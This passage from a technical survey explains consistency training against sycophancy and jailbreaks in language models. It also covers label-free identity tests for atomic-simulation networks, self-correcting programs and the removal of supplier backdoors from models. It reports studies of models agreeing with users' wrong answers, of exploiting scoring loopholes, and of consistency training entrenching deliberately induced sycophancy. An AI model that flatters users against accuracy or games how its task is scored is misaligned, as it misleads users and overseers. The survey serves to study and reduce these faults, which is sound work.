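Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It breaks the second identity, and consistency training tries to repair this. The version that matches outputs, which James Chua and colleagues introduced, has four steps:

1. Take a clean question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5".
2. Run the model on it and record the answer.
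3. Add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as "I like answer B, but what do you think?"
4. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the question with the cue.

Nobody has to supply the correct answer. Because the recorded answers stay fixed, a model cannot satisfy the training objective by giving every question the same answer, as it could with a symmetry penalty alone.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare this with matching internal activations, the numbers that a transformer computes for each piece of text at each layer. Let h(t, l) be the activations at position t and layer l when the cue is present, and h₀(t, l) those of the original model on the clean question. The second method minimises the average of

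‖h(t, l) − h₀(t, l)‖²

over all layers and over the positions in the text that follows the cue, which is the same in both prompts. Matching at every position made training unstable.

Before training anything this way, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read questions with a cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying a single layer raised the share only to 65%, so they chose to match all layers.

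They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The first column gives the share of questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested. The second gives its accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion.

| Training | Avoided the suggested answer | Accuracy without a cue |
|---|---|---|
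| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Matching outputs | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Matching activations | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Imitating an older model's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Matching outputs gave a modest but clear improvement and lowered accuracy by about one point. Matching activations lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and its improvement was within the margin of error. Gemini had little sycophancy to remove, and both methods achieved more on other models. Gemma 3 27B, for example, went from 67.8% to about 80% with either method, and its accuracy rose slightly. The last row of the table shows the advantage of using the model's own answers, since the older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was much weaker than Gemini.

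Training a model to match outputs changes it differently from training it to match activations. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match outputs, the distance between its activations on the clean and cued prompts grew. Training it to match activations barely reduced the loss on outputs. A model can therefore give matching answers to two prompts while processing them differently.

Irpan and colleagues also used both methods to teach models to refuse a harmful request however the user framed it. Matching outputs was more effective, but it also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. Matching activations had a smaller effect on refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

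### Other internal components

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two targets for matching: the activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, and the weights that the attention heads give to earlier positions. They measured how much a suggestion raised the probability of the suggested answer, and what share of that increase remained after training. The table gives averages over five models.

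| What training matches | Shift remaining on MMLU | Shift remaining on held-out biased prompts | Agreement with the user on a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Outputs | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| Main activations | 3% | 4% | 80% |
| Feed-forward activations | 10% | 19% | 84% |
| Attention weights | 9% | 2% | 84% |

The separate test includes questions about politics and philosophy, and agreement of 50% would mean no sycophancy. The methods that nearly eliminated the effect of a suggested answer removed only 15% to 25% of the agreement above that level. Matching outputs seems to have done slightly better, but mostly because agreement fell from 92% to 46% in one model, Gemma 3 27B, while the other four models changed little.

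Matching outputs was much less effective here than in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, so the training settings probably matter as much as the choice of target.

### Training on the model's current answers

In ordinary output matching, the model imitates answers recorded before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own answer to the cued question at each step. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean question and scores the answer piece by piece. For each piece y, the training signal is

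δ = log(probability of y from the trained model, with the cue) − log(probability of y from the frozen copy, without it).

If the trained model gives "B" a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, δ is log 8, or about 2.1, and training makes "B" less likely. Training therefore corrects the model on the mistakes it currently makes.

On average, the three models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after imitating recorded answers and 8.1% with the new method. Most of that 8.1% is probably not sycophancy, because the cue added only one to three percentage points and the models would often have chosen the same wrong option without it. The new method also did less damage to other abilities. On three general tests, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points after imitating recorded answers, but no more than about 7 with the new method.

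The test used new questions and a wide range of wordings, but the cue was always a statement in favour of a wrong option, as in training. The results therefore do not show whether the method works on other kinds of cue.

### Cues absent from training

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this directly, though only on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared four methods: matching outputs, matching main activations, matching attention weights, and rate matching. Rate matching uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it. Every training cue was a suggested answer placed before the question. The test added five other kinds of cue, including a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation, a distracting fact and a set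 of wrongly answered examples.

All four methods made the models follow the trained cue less, but they had a weaker effect on the other five kinds of cue. In Llama, matching outputs had almost no effect on those five. Rate matching generalised best to the other kinds, but in Gemma this was partly because the model had come to favour D, which it answered on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that favours D will appear to resist any cue that names another letter.

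When the same cue came at the very end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow it. "Ignore the suggestion" and "ignore a suggestion that comes before the question" fit the training data equally well, much as "get the coin" and "go to the end" did in CoinRun. When Gupta and colleagues varied the cue's position in training, output matching also worked at the end of the prompt. In Llama, however, varying the position halved the effect on cues at the start.

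Training Gemma on its own answers to questions without cues still achieved two-thirds of the reduction that output matching achieved for the trained cue.

### When the user is right

Gupta and colleagues also tested correct suggestions. They took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about the same for each.

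The training data encouraged this, since four-fifths of the suggestions were wrong. On a question with four options, a suggestion that is right 20% of the time is slightly worse than a random guess. A model that does not know the answer also cannot tell a right suggestion from a wrong one with the same wording, so no training could teach it to follow only the right ones. But it could learn to give more weight to a user who offers a reason or has relevant expertise. Gupta and colleagues suggest rewarding correct answers instead of consistent ones, and cite a study that did this with suggestions that were right half the time. The models in that study still benefited from correct suggestions.

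### Consistently wrong answers

The main objection to consistency training is that it copies the errors in the clean answers. If a model gets 10% of clean questions wrong and training makes it perfectly invariant, it will get the same 10% wrong whatever the user says. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the suggestion was correct on 239 of the 1,213 training questions. Gemma's clean answer disagreed with the correct suggestion on 144 of these and Llama's on 114, so on those questions output matching trained the models to reject a correct suggestion.

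Consistency training can also reinforce bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first made models sycophantic on purpose by training them on examples in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The resulting models also tended to confirm wrong answers. Matching activations then raised this sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and only 2 of 20 runs reduced it. Matching outputs raised it by 10.0 points, but results varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance.

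Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to how the models behaved at the start. Irpan and colleagues used models whose clean answers were mostly free of sycophancy, while the clean answers of Africa and Mani's deliberately altered models often contained it. The same methods sharply reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that this behaviour was less stable across prompts than sycophancy, so pressure towards consistency weakened it. Their models are artificial, and in a comparison that also covered their other consistency methods, sycophancy barely increased in models that had already received standard assistant training.

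Irpan and colleagues accept the premise of the objection. They present consistency training as a way to extend a model's existing good behaviour, not to create new good behaviour, and warn that it can make a model consistently unsafe. Of the three premises, consistency training addresses only the learning premise. The developer still has to make sure that the clean answers are right and that the cue is irrelevant.

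One precaution is to train only on questions where the clean answer is good, as Irpan and colleagues did in their work on refusals. For factual questions, this requires knowing the correct answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Gupta and colleagues tried a version that used them, keeping the clean answers that were right, correcting the wrong ones where the user's suggestion was right, and dropping the remaining questions. The models then lost less of their ability to benefit from correct suggestions, but also became less resistant to wrong ones.

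## Checking identities without knowing the right answers

Correcting a model's clean answers requires knowing which are right, and for many systems nobody knows this. A developer can still test whether the outputs obey an identity by transforming an input, running the system on both versions and comparing the results. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

For example, the mirror image of a sonar video shows every salmon swimming the opposite way. A counting system should therefore find as many fish moving left in the original as it finds moving right in the mirror image. Suppose it finds 40 and 46. Nobody has counted the fish by hand, but both numbers should equal the same true count, so the two errors add up to at least 6, and at least one of the numbers is off by 3 or more.

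In general, if the target function obeys the identity and g preserves distances, then

d(f(gx), g f(x)) ≤ (error at gx) + (error at x).

The left side can be computed without labels. A large difference means the system is wrong on at least one of the two inputs, but doesn't show which one. The system can also be wrong on both when the difference is zero, for example if it finds 40 fish both times when there were 60.

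### Fourteen tests for models of atoms

Physics supplies many identities for networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, turned fourteen such properties into tests and ran them on 64 pretrained models. None of the tests needs a quantum-mechanical calculation of the right answer. Five concern symmetry, five check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, three use statistics from a simulation at constant temperature, and one measures how smoothly the force changes as a bond stretches. Here are four of them:

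- Rotate a cluster of 13 atoms in eight random ways. The energy should stay the same and the forces should turn with the cluster.
- Stack eight copies of a crystal's repeating cell into one larger cell. The energy should be eight times as large.
- Move one atom slightly and record the change in the force on another, then swap their roles. If all the forces come from a single energy, the two responses are equal.
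- Run a simulation for 100 steps, reverse every velocity and run 100 more. The atoms should return to where they started.

Each test produces a deviation d, which is zero for a perfect result, and converts it into a score

S = exp(−d/λ),

where λ is a fixed scale for that test. A deviation of zero scores 1, and a deviation equal to λ scores about 0.37. The overall score is the geometric mean of the separate scores, so a single failure lowers it a great deal. Scores below 10⁻¹² count as 10⁻¹², which means that a model with thirteen perfect scores and one at this floor gets 10^(−12/14), or about 0.14.

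A model can score well on an identity test and still be less accurate than one that scores badly. Hänseroth and Dreßler showed this by altering the Lennard-Jones potential, a textbook formula for the energy between pairs of atoms. One alteration changed the energy by an average of 0.089 electronvolts per atom but scored 1.00 on the rotation test, because it depended only on distances from the cluster's centre and so respected rotation. Another changed the energy by only 0.024 electronvolts but scored 0.00, because it favoured a fixed direction in space.

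The reported errors on held-out data were small for all 64 models, but their overall scores ranged from 0.95 down to 0.01. On the rotation test, models with the symmetry built in, such as MACE and NequIP, scored above 0.98. The PET, ORB and AllScaIP models, which have to learn it from data, scored close to zero. A model can also do well on one symmetry and badly on a related one. The UMA models scored between 0.65 and 0.91 on rotation, but at most 0.18 on a test that depends on mirror symmetry. Averaging the predictions for a crystal and its inverted copy removes that fault exactly, but takes twice as much computation.

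The tests can also measure the effect of an architectural choice. ORB-v3 comes in two versions that share most of the network. The version that predicts forces directly scored 0.21 on a test of whether the force along a bond matches the slope of the energy, compared with 0.82 for the version that derives forces from the energy.

Some low scores have causes other than a broken identity. Most of the models calculate in single precision, and rounding adds to their deviations. The 14 models that can use double precision had a median overall score of 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the others, but all 14 belong to the MACE and DPA families, so the difference may also reflect architecture. One of the symmetry tests also has a questionable target. It counts the distortions of a relaxed cluster that take almost no energy, and the correct count is assumed to be exactly six (three shifts and three rotations).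 A distortion counts if its stiffness is below 1% of the largest, so even a real cluster would fail if it had one very soft vibration. The best model scored 0.86 on this test and the median was 0.61.

### What a near-zero score means

The scale λ determines how large a deviation has to be before the score drops sharply. On the rotation test, the deviation d is the average change in the cluster's energy, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), plus the average discrepancy in the forces, in meV per ångström, and λ is 1. The table shows what would happen with other choices of λ if only the forces deviated.

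| Force discrepancy (meV/Å) | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 | Score, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.37 |

A discrepancy of 10 meV/Å scores practically zero, even though it is smaller than the force error of 14.7 meV/Å that Elhag and colleagues reported for their largest model after long training. The tests' pass mark is more lenient than the score. A model passes the rotation test if the energy change and the force discrepancy are both below 5, so a model with 4 for each would pass with a score of exp(−8), or 0.0003.

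The published scores allow a rough estimate of the deviation for one of the PET models, PET-OAM-XL. Its rotation score rounds to 0.000 and its overall score is 0.11. Given its other thirteen scores, the overall score could be that low only if the rotation score was near the floor of 10⁻¹², which implies a deviation above 24 for each chemical element tested. A deviation of 24 could mean that the energy of the whole cluster changes by 12 meV, or about 1 meV per atom, and that the forces differ by 12 meV/Å. Errors of that size would be ordinary for such a model, but the deviation could also be a hundred times larger and produce the same score.

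Whether such a discrepancy matters depends on the use, as PET's strong benchmark results and its failure on the titanium crystal showed. A developer would do better to compare d itself with the largest discrepancy the application can tolerate.

The choice of λ also affects how much each test counts towards the combined score. For the force along a bond, λ is 50 meV/Å, so a discrepancy of 10 meV/Å scores 0.82. The same discrepancy scores 0.00005 on rotation, so the geometric mean gives the rotation failure far more weight. PET-OAM-XL's arithmetic mean over the fourteen tests is 0.75, but its geometric mean is 0.11.

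### A more accurate model that stopped working

Hänseroth and Dreßler also fine-tuned a small MACE model, training it further on 572 configurations of molybdenum disulfide with missing sulphur atoms. They compared three methods. The first adjusted all the weights. The second, LoRA, froze the weights and trained small added matrices. The third, multi-head replay, trained on the new data and part of the original data together. They then tested each model on a material absent from the fine-tuning data, a pure sulphur crystal, in a 10,000-step simulation at 300 kelvin. Force errors in the table are in eV/Å.

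| Model | Force error, held-out disulfide | Force error, sulphur crystal | Overall score | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.252 | 0.175 | 0.91 | completed |
| All weights adjusted | 0.055 | 0.501 | 0.04 | failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.791 | 0.88 | completed |
| Multi-head replay | 0.151 | 0.578 | 0.99 | completed |

Only the model with the lowest held-out error failed. Its simulation reached 1,960 kelvin within 100 steps and soon produced coordinates that were no longer numbers. Measuring force errors on the sulphur crystal would not have identified the failing model either, because this model had the smallest error of the three fine-tuned models on that crystal.

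The tests of rotation and energy conservation did not reveal the failures, because MACE satisfies those identities whatever its weights are. The failures appeared in properties the architecture does not guarantee. For example, the part of the energy that depends on three atoms together should fall to zero as one of them moves far away, but in this model it did not.

Four models, one of which failed, are weak evidence that the overall score predicts unstable simulations in general. The LoRA model scored only 0.20 on smoothness and still completed its run. But running the fourteen tests on the model that failed took 76 seconds, so a developer could easily repeat them throughout fine-tuning.

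### Correcting a program with its own outputs

If errors are rare enough, we can use an identity to correct them as well as detect them. Around 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to correct a faulty program's answers by running it on other inputs, a method that Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

Suppose that the target function is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and that the inputs are whole numbers that wrap round at some limit, like the hours on a clock. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. To find f(x) with a program P that is sometimes wrong, choose r at random, compute

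P(x + r) − P(r),

repeat this with new values of r, and take the most common answer.

For example, let f(x) = 3x, with all numbers taken modulo 100, and suppose that P wrongly gives 61 at x = 20. With r = 47, we can get the correct answer without running P on 20, because P(67) − P(47) = 1 − 41 = −40, which is 60 modulo 100.

Because r is uniformly random, x + r is too, whatever x is. If P is wrong on 5% of inputs, each of the two outputs is wrong with probability 5%, so a single vote is wrong with probability at most 10%. The majority of eleven independent votes can be wrong only if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is at most

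Σ C(11, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 11,

which is about 0.03%. The same bound holds for every x, including inputs on which P always fails. If 15% of inputs are faulty, a vote can be wrong 30% of the time, and eleven votes leave an error of up to 7.8%. At 25%, the bound for a single vote reaches one half, and adding votes no longer guarantees an improvement.

A majority vote discards minority answers, while group averaging mixes them into the result. But voting requires correct votes to agree exactly. A network that predicts real numbers is usually slightly wrong everywhere, so its votes would all differ, and one would have to use something like their median instead.

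All this assumes that P is right on most inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-testing checks that assumption, again without a list of correct outputs. It draws random pairs and counts how often P(x₁ + x₂) differs from P(x₁) + P(x₂). As with Cauchy's equation, this test doesn't determine the multiplier, so a program that computes 2x instead of 3x would pass. A second test checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 3 for random z. For multiplication modulo a number, Warmbrand gives a version that almost always passes a program with errors on at most one input in 864 and almost always rejects one with errors on at least one in 16. A program with an error rate between those two may pass or fail.

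Ordinary multiplication does not need the further test, because its identity already contains the multiplier. For example, a program might multiply by 3, with inputs that wrap round at 16 and outputs that do not wrap. The inputs 9 and 10 add up to 19, which wraps round to 3. Their outputs add up to 27 + 30 = 57. This equals the output for 3 plus 3 × 16, or 9 + 48. A program that always returns zero fails this check, because 0 does not equal 0 + 48.

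### Where the random inputs must fall

The guarantee depends on the random inputs landing where the program is mostly right, but learned functions often fail over a whole region instead of at scattered points. Suppose a network P learned f(x) = 3x, this time without wrapping, from whole numbers up to 99 and gives wrong answers for everything larger. Computing f(150) as P(150 + r) − P(r), with r between 0 and 99, requires evaluating P at 150 or above, so every vote may be wrong.

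Another way of splitting the input works much better:

f(150) = f(75 + r) + f(75 − r).

With r between −24 and 24, both inputs lie between 51 and 99. Self-correction can therefore work in a new region if the identity breaks the new input into familiar ones, which is the connection premise again. The number of pieces also matters, because their chances of error can add up. An input of 1,000 needs at least eleven pieces of 99 or less. If each piece has a 5% chance of a wrong output, a single vote combining all eleven could be wrong up to 55% of the time, so a majority vote no longer guarantees the right answer.

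### Searching for useful identities

A randomized self-reduction is a formula that recovers f(x) from the values of f at random inputs. Experts derived such formulas by hand for about forty years. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) automated the search with a system called Bitween. Bitween runs a program at x, x + r, x − r, xr and r for many random values, uses regression to find an equation that relates the outputs, and drops the terms with small coefficients. It then tries to prove the equation by symbolic algebra. It found reductions for 43 of 80 mathematical functions, and for 64 when language models could suggest other inputs to query.

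One discovery was the first known reduction for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is common in neural networks. Writing A for σ(x + r) and B for σ(r), the formula is equivalent to

σ(x) = A(1 − B) / (A + B − 2AB).

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.75, then σ(x) is 0.225/0.3 = 0.75. Other formulas give a function's value at a larger input from its values at smaller ones. For f(x) = exp(x²), the language models found that f(x)·f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)), so f(5) is the product of f(3) and f(4).

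The search also produced many unreliable relations. The regression version found 133 equations, but only 87 of them were confirmed algebraically. Equations for the sigmoid can be checked this way because the function has a formula, whereas the labels of photographs do not.

Strictly, self-correction with these formulas requires each query to be uniformly distributed over the whole set of inputs. Erata and colleagues sampled numbers between −10 and 10, but x + r can fall outside such an interval. For x = 10, it ranges from 0 to 20, and the program may be less reliable above 10.

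### Removing a hidden fault from a model

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies self-correction to backdoors, which are hidden faults that a model's supplier can trigger. In the paper's example, a tax authority buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud. The supplier has rigged the model to approve a fraudulent return when the address is written in a slightly different way. Earlier work had proved that some backdoors cannot be detected without breaking standard cryptography.

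Self-correction can remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it, because it does not rely on the model's answer to the suspicious input. It queries the model on random inputs that are related to one another but individually follow the distribution of the ordinary population. A model that is accurate on that population will answer most of them correctly. Randomized smoothing, an existing defence, would be less safe because it queries only inputs close to the suspicious one, and the supplier could have corrupted the model's answers to all of them.

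The proofs rely on a strong assumption about the correct labels, which must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model that the buyer cannot verify. Whether a photograph shows a cat is far from a linear function of its pixels, so the linear method does not apply to that task. The repaired answers are guaranteed to have good accuracy on average and to be nearly the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but not to be correct on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

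### Passing the tests and still being wrong

A function can satisfy an identity and still be useless. For example, the zero function is linear, and a constant function is invariant. The unaltered Lennard-Jones potential scores 0.99 overall in Hänseroth and Dreßler's tests, but they point out that it describes real materials poorly.

A few labelled examples would be enough to detect the zero function or a constant, but other failures are much less obvious. Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that a model of atoms can satisfy the symmetries, conserve energy and have tiny errors on typical arrangements, yet still produce long-run simulations that are almost entirely wrong.

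In the long run, a simulation at constant temperature T visits an arrangement x with probability proportional to exp(−V(x)/kT), where V is the energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. A simulation with a learned energy V̂ follows the same rule with V̂ in place of V. Suppose that N atoms can form a rare structure with a true probability of e⁻ᴺ, and that the learned energy is too low by 2kT per atom for this structure and exact for every other arrangement. The error multiplies the structure's weight by e²ᴺ, from e⁻ᴺ to eᴺ.

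With ten atoms, the simulation should spend about 0.005% of its time in the rare structure, but it spends 99.995% there. Averaged over the true distribution, the energy error is only about 0.0009kT. With 100 atoms, the average error is around 10⁻⁴¹kT, so no held-out test would detect it.

Ananth and Yue measure the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For smooth, energy-conserving models without other restrictions, they prove that this distance can approach 1 while the average errors in energy and force shrink exponentially as the number of atoms grows.

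Symmetric models are harder to fool in this way. They usually add up a contribution from each atom that depends only on its surroundings, so they cannot respond to the rare structure as a whole. But if its surroundings look unusual around every atom, a small error in each contribution can add up. The theorem for these models assumes that:

- the true energy is also a sum of local contributions, with limited curvature;
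- each atom's surroundings contain a limited number of atoms, and smooth properties of the whole arrangement rarely stray far from their averages;
- a competing structure exists whose local surroundings differ measurably from the usual ones around every atom, and its true probability falls no faster than exponentially with the number of atoms.

A different crystal form of the same material might meet the last condition. Ananth and Yue then construct a model that respects shifts, rotations, reflections and reorderings, and derives its forces from its energy. As the number of atoms grows, the model's error per atom stays below a fixed limit, but the distance between the true and simulated distributions approaches 1. The error per atom does not shrink towards zero because, by chance, a few atoms in an ordinary arrangement have surroundings like those in the competing structure. A developer could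 validate the model on a small crystal, find the same error per atom on a large one, and still get a much worse simulation of the large one.

Tests of symmetry and energy conservation would not detect the problem, since the model satisfies both exactly. Hänseroth and Dreßler's constant-temperature tests would probably miss it too, because they compare a model's simulation with the model's own energy.

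These worst-case results prove that such models exist, not that training produces them, and Ananth and Yue say that they do not imply that any particular model will fail. In experiments, they saw something similar after ordinary training, but in a simpler setting. They trained plain networks, without built-in symmetry, on an idealised argon crystal. Simulations were accurate with up to 96 atoms, but with 128 atoms the simulated crystal fell apart in all four runs, although errors on held-out forces stayed very small. Increasing the training set from 80,000 to 500,000 configurations did not substantially help. Adding a fixed energy penalty for arrangements far from the training data kept the atoms' mean squared displacement within about 2% of the correct value.

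The penalty works in the direction of a condition that provably rules out the wrong long-run distribution. The learned energy must never be much too low, even for arrangements absent from training:

V̂(x) ≥ V(x) − δ for every x.

It must also satisfy V̂(x) ≤ V(x) + δ′ on a set of typical arrangements with true probability at least 1 − η. The total variation distance is then at most

1 − exp(−(δ + δ′)/kT) + η.

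Replacing V with V̂ multiplies each arrangement's weight by exp((V − V̂)/kT). This factor is at most exp(δ/kT) everywhere and at least exp(−δ′/kT) for the typical arrangements. After the weights are rescaled to sum to one, each typical arrangement therefore keeps at least a fraction exp(−(δ + δ′)/kT) of its true probability. If δ + δ′ is 0.1kT and η is 1%, the distance is at most 10.5%.

The condition is demanding because δ and δ′ refer to the total energy. For 1,000 atoms, 0.1kT in total is only 0.0001kT per atom. But the condition allows the learned energy to be far too high for atypical arrangements, since that only makes the simulation avoid them.

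Even when the long-run distribution is right, a simulation may take too long to reach it. Ananth and Yue construct models that match every training example exactly and have almost the right long-run distribution, but whose simulations stay near their starting point for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. They guarantee that a simulation converges exponentially fast if the learned energy is within δ of the true energy everywhere, and if the true distribution and the curvature of the learned energy meet further conditions.

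Nobody yet has a general way to enforce the lower bound without detailed knowledge of the true energy. Some models add a fixed repulsion between atoms that come very close together, but the constructed failures can occur without such close atoms. Checking the bound would require reference calculations for atomic arrangements missing from the training data, and comparing a model's outputs with one another cannot replace those calculations.
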